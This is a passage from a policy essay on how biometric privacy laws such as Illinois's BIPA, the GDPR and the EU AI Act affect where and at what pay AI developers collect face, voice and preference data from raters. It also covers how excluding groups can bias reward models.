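When a vendor excludes Illinois, the work goes to people in states with weaker biometric laws, and some of it pays well. SIS Research's *Project Humus* offers twins $600 each for a two-to-three-hour video session in Atlanta, Cleveland, New Jersey, Las Vegas or New York. OneForma's *Data Collection* offers $200 to $350 for sessions in New York, New Jersey and Las Vegas in which people speak, smile and turn their heads for a camera.

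None of these five places is in Illinois, Texas or Washington. That is weak evidence of avoidance, since five places picked at random in proportion to population would miss all three states about 44% of the time.

Pay is much lower for recordings that almost anyone can make. CrowdGen, a platform owned by the data vendor Appen, offers up to $400 for 32 to 35 hours of watching short videos while recording the phone's screen in its 2026 advert *Social Media Video Evaluator*. Freelancer's *Data Collector Egocentric Video* advertises $8 an hour in the United States and $5 in Latin America for filming one's daily routine.

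| Work | Where | Approximate pay per hour, before bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Video of twins (SIS Research) | Five US locations | $200–300 |
| Face and voice recording (OneForma) | New York, New Jersey, Las Vegas | $67–140 |
| African American voices (DataForce) | US except three states | At least $30 |
| Videos of local places (Aquent) | US except six states | $25 |
| Short scripts (TaskVerse) | US except three states | At least $17.50 |
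| Screen recordings (CrowdGen) | US | $11–13 |
| Video of daily life (Freelancer) | US | $8 |
| Video of daily life (Freelancer) | Latin America | $5 |

These are advertised rates from a handful of projects, so they can't establish typical pay. They suggest that bargaining power depends heavily on how rare a person's face or voice is. Twins can ask for high pay wherever they live, but a rater who only chooses between answers is easy to replace.

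### From raters to users, or to other signals

The EU's AI Act bans developers from scoring raters' emotions but lets them score users' emotions under certain conditions, which gives them a reason to switch from raters to users. Developers also have far more users than raters and don't have to pay them. But no developer is known to have switched from scoring raters' faces in the EU to scoring users' faces. The incentive will weaken in December 2027, when the Act's high-risk requirements start to apply.

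Washington's health data law creates the opposite incentive, because a developer in Seattle has fewer duties if it records its own employees instead of users. Laws that protect one group more than another can therefore shift collection toward either users or employees.

Developers can also collect signals that biometric laws don't cover. Replacing facial scoring with ratings serves the law's purpose, because people then choose what to reveal. Screen recordings are a more worrying substitute. CrowdGen's project doesn't need anyone's face or voice, but a recording of 350 videos from someone's own social media accounts may well reveal their politics, religion or health worries.

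Vendors still collect more than text. Handshake AI's *AI Video Trainer* advertises work that includes evaluating chatbot answers and, for some projects, recording videos of oneself. The same people may therefore supply both preferences and biometric data, and a vendor that excludes a state because of the videos may also lose ratings from that state's residents.

### Did the laws send work abroad?

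The best available evidence on where people are filmed with their consent comes from fairness datasets, collections of images that developers use to test whether software works equally well for different groups. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduces FHIBE, a fairness dataset with 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The paper compares FHIBE with two versions of Meta's Casual Conversations, also made with consent, and with datasets such as COCO, whose makers took images from the internet.

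| Share of images or videos from | FHIBE | Casual Conversations 1 | Casual Conversations 2 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 0% | 49.8% | 11.4% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 34.2% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4.2% | 0% | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| North America | 6.0% | 100% | 7.7% | 48.3% |

Consent-based datasets include few people from Europe, while COCO has many European images. Xiang and colleagues note that earlier consent-based fairness datasets lack data from places with strict rules, such as the EU. This would fit with the GDPR deterring teams that ask permission. But the teams had another good reason to recruit elsewhere, since existing datasets contained few people from Africa, Asia or Latin America. The second version of Casual Conversations also includes people from Brazil, where the law on biometric data is strict.

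Collection also continues in Europe. Focus Data's *Face Motion Video Contributor Job* offers $7 for a 10-to-20-second face video in countries including France, Germany and Poland, with a signed digital consent form. Appen recruits people in Croatia to record 150 voice prompts, and DataForce's *Viola* lists voice recording sessions in Paris and Pune, India.

Researchers sometimes choose poorer countries for reasons other than avoiding the law. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) describes a project that paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which uses the same collection of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people, explains that earlier privacy researchers had paid little attention to these countries.

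The project still raises a question about bargaining power. The researchers set the payment at or above the local minimum wage for the time the task was expected to take. Uploading a history takes little time, but the file can contain years of someone's private life, so a commercial buyer could use the same wage formula to get intimate data very cheaply. The researchers removed names on the participants' own devices, but they accepted that no automatic method reliably removes every identifying detail, and decided not to publish the conversations.

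#### Timing points to wages

The best-known cases of data work moving abroad neither came after biometric laws nor involved mainly faces and voices, as we would expect if the laws had caused the move. Samasource, now called Sama, began sending digital work to poorer countries in 2008 and built a large workforce in Kenya. The Philippines already had a big outsourcing industry. Illinois also passed BIPA in 2008, but companies had little reason to fear it until lawsuits became common about a decade later.

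Venezuelans joined data-labelling platforms in large numbers around 2018, when their country's economy was collapsing. Many of them labelled street scenes for self-driving cars. Hyperinflation explains their arrival much better than the GDPR, the European privacy law that took effect that year.

Developers also hired people abroad for text work, where they had no biometric law to avoid. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported that Sama's workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) surveyed 19 of the raters who compared written answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of those who answered, and Americans 17%.

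Low wages therefore explain most of the movement. The law could still have an effect if face and voice projects were more likely than text projects to go abroad, but no one has published figures comparing the two.

#### What economists have measured

Economists have studied how the GDPR changed companies' use of data, but not how it changed where companies collect human feedback. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares European firms with similar American ones, using records from a large cloud computing provider. It finds that the GDPR led European firms to reduce data storage by 26% and computing by 15%, relative to the American firms.

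Those results show that privacy law can change how much data companies handle, but not whether the missing data moved to another country or was never collected. If a Paris lab stopped storing recordings and bought finished labels from a vendor in Nairobi, it would look the same in these figures as a lab that had recorded fewer people. The study also covers business data of every kind, of which preference data is a tiny part.

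*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites before and after the GDPR took effect. The sites sharply reduced their connections to outside technology providers, even sites that the GDPR didn't bind. Strict law in one place can thus raise standards elsewhere, which works against displacement. It did so for FHIBE, whose makers designed their consent form to satisfy the GDPR and let people in every country withdraw. But a vendor that hires raters country by country has less reason to extend the strictest rules to all of them than a website that can easily use one design for everyone.

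### Whose reactions define a good answer?

A reward model learns what the people in its data prefer, so excluding people can change what it treats as a good answer. The size of the change depends on how many people are missing and how different they are. If $s$ is the excluded share of the population, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the shares of included and excluded people who prefer a given answer, the error in the overall estimate is:

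$$\text{error} = s \times (p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{out}})$$

Suppose 50% of people in Illinois, Texas and Washington prefer the more cautious of two answers, compared with 60% in the other 47 states. If the developer excluded those three states, which have 15% of the population, it would estimate national support for the cautious answer at 60% instead of 58.5%. The error is only 1.5 points, even though the two groups of states differ by 10. If the developer instead hired only raters from a country where 50% prefer the cautious answer, and used their choices to train a model for Americans, the estimate would be off by 8.5 points. Moving work abroad can therefore affect a model much more than excluding a few states, whatever the reason for the move.

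Averages hide the effect on small groups. A voice system trained on few recordings of Black Texans or people with speech disabilities may work well overall and still misrecognize their speech. If a chatbot learns from spoken complaints but the software transcribes someone's speech badly, the chatbot may miss that person's complaints or learn the wrong lesson from them. The Speech Accessibility Project could improve preference data by making transcription more accurate, even though it doesn't collect preference data itself.

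Written instructions make explicit feedback depend less on where a rater lives. A lab can tell people in Manila and Chicago to prefer accurate answers over friendly ones, and check whether they do. Raters can't apply such instructions to involuntary expressions like frowns. Since expressions vary between cultures, a classifier trained on faces in one country may misread people in another, and a reward model trained on the classifier's output would learn those errors as preferences.

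Face software can also fail before it tries to read an emotion. In the tasks that Xiang and colleagues tested, the groups for whom models performed worst more often included older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. The results varied by model and task, so hiring more African raters won't automatically help. If the software loses track of an older rater's face, the vendor doesn't get the reactions of someone it recruited and paid.

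### The case that these laws protect people too much

An adult with Parkinson's in Chicago may want to contribute recordings so that voice assistants understand people with the disease. This person knows the project's purpose, would sign a form and would be paid, so the exclusion does not clearly protect anyone. The Illinois narrators allege that companies took their voices without asking. If they are right, the law has deterred recruiters who ask for consent but not companies that don't.

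This objection is serious, but it is partly about how companies respond to the laws. No law requires them to exclude a whole state. *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (2022), an analysis of BIPA, argues for investment in open datasets that comply with privacy law and include diverse, fairly paid people. FHIBE shows that this is possible, since it includes Europeans and the people in its images were paid a median of 12 times the local minimum wage.

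Collecting images with consent is also expensive. Xiang and colleagues spent nearly $308,500 on 28,703 images and about $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. They had to drop 5,855 images because of problems with consent or copyright forms. The total comes to about $74 for each image they kept, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. This method is too expensive for a developer that wants to train on a billion faces.

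A feedback project is much smaller. The work of getting consent depends mainly on the number of people, and one rater can make thousands of judgements under a single release. A vendor with 400 raters needs 400 forms, so excluding Illinois is more a convenience than a necessity. The deletion deadline is also less of a problem for preference data.

The argument is stronger for shared research datasets, which need to last. Illinois could let adults agree in writing to longer storage for research while keeping their right to sue over secret collection. Legislators would have to define research narrowly, or companies would label product development as research.

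Changing the law alone wouldn't fix under-representation. *Market shaping via digital public infrastructure for assistive technology* (2026) reports that many datasets on disability are hard to find or not openly shared, and that many public brain-signal datasets come from healthy participants. Better access and more trusted recruiters would help with those gaps even in states without a biometric law.

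### What data would settle the question

Vendors have most of the necessary data. For each project, they could publish the month, the raters' country or state, the kind of signal collected, the hourly pay and any places they excluded, without naming clients or raters. Researchers could then see whether projects moved after a law changed and whether the people who got the work were paid less.

The EU's emotion ban offers a useful test because it began on a known date, 2 February 2025. Researchers could compare projects that score raters' faces with projects that collect only text ratings. If wages or exchange rates caused European work to decline, both kinds should decline. If the ban caused it, face scoring should fall by more:

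$$\text{effect of the ban} = (\text{change in face scoring}) - (\text{change in text rating})$$

For example, if the EU's share of face-scoring work fell from 20% to 5% while its share of text rating fell from 20% to 17%, the ban's estimated effect would be a drop of 12 percentage points. The researchers would also need to check that the two shares had been moving together before the ban, and that vendors hadn't relabelled face scoring as something else. They could then trace the face-scoring work to see whether it had moved to people with less protection or disappeared.

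California's ban on inferring employees' emotions will provide another test from January 2027, and vendors could start recording baseline data now. Detecting a shift from raters to users would require developers to disclose how much emotion data they collect from each group. To measure the effect on the model, a lab could train one reward model on data from raters everywhere and another on the same data without raters from the excluded places, then test both on new choices made by people who live in those places.
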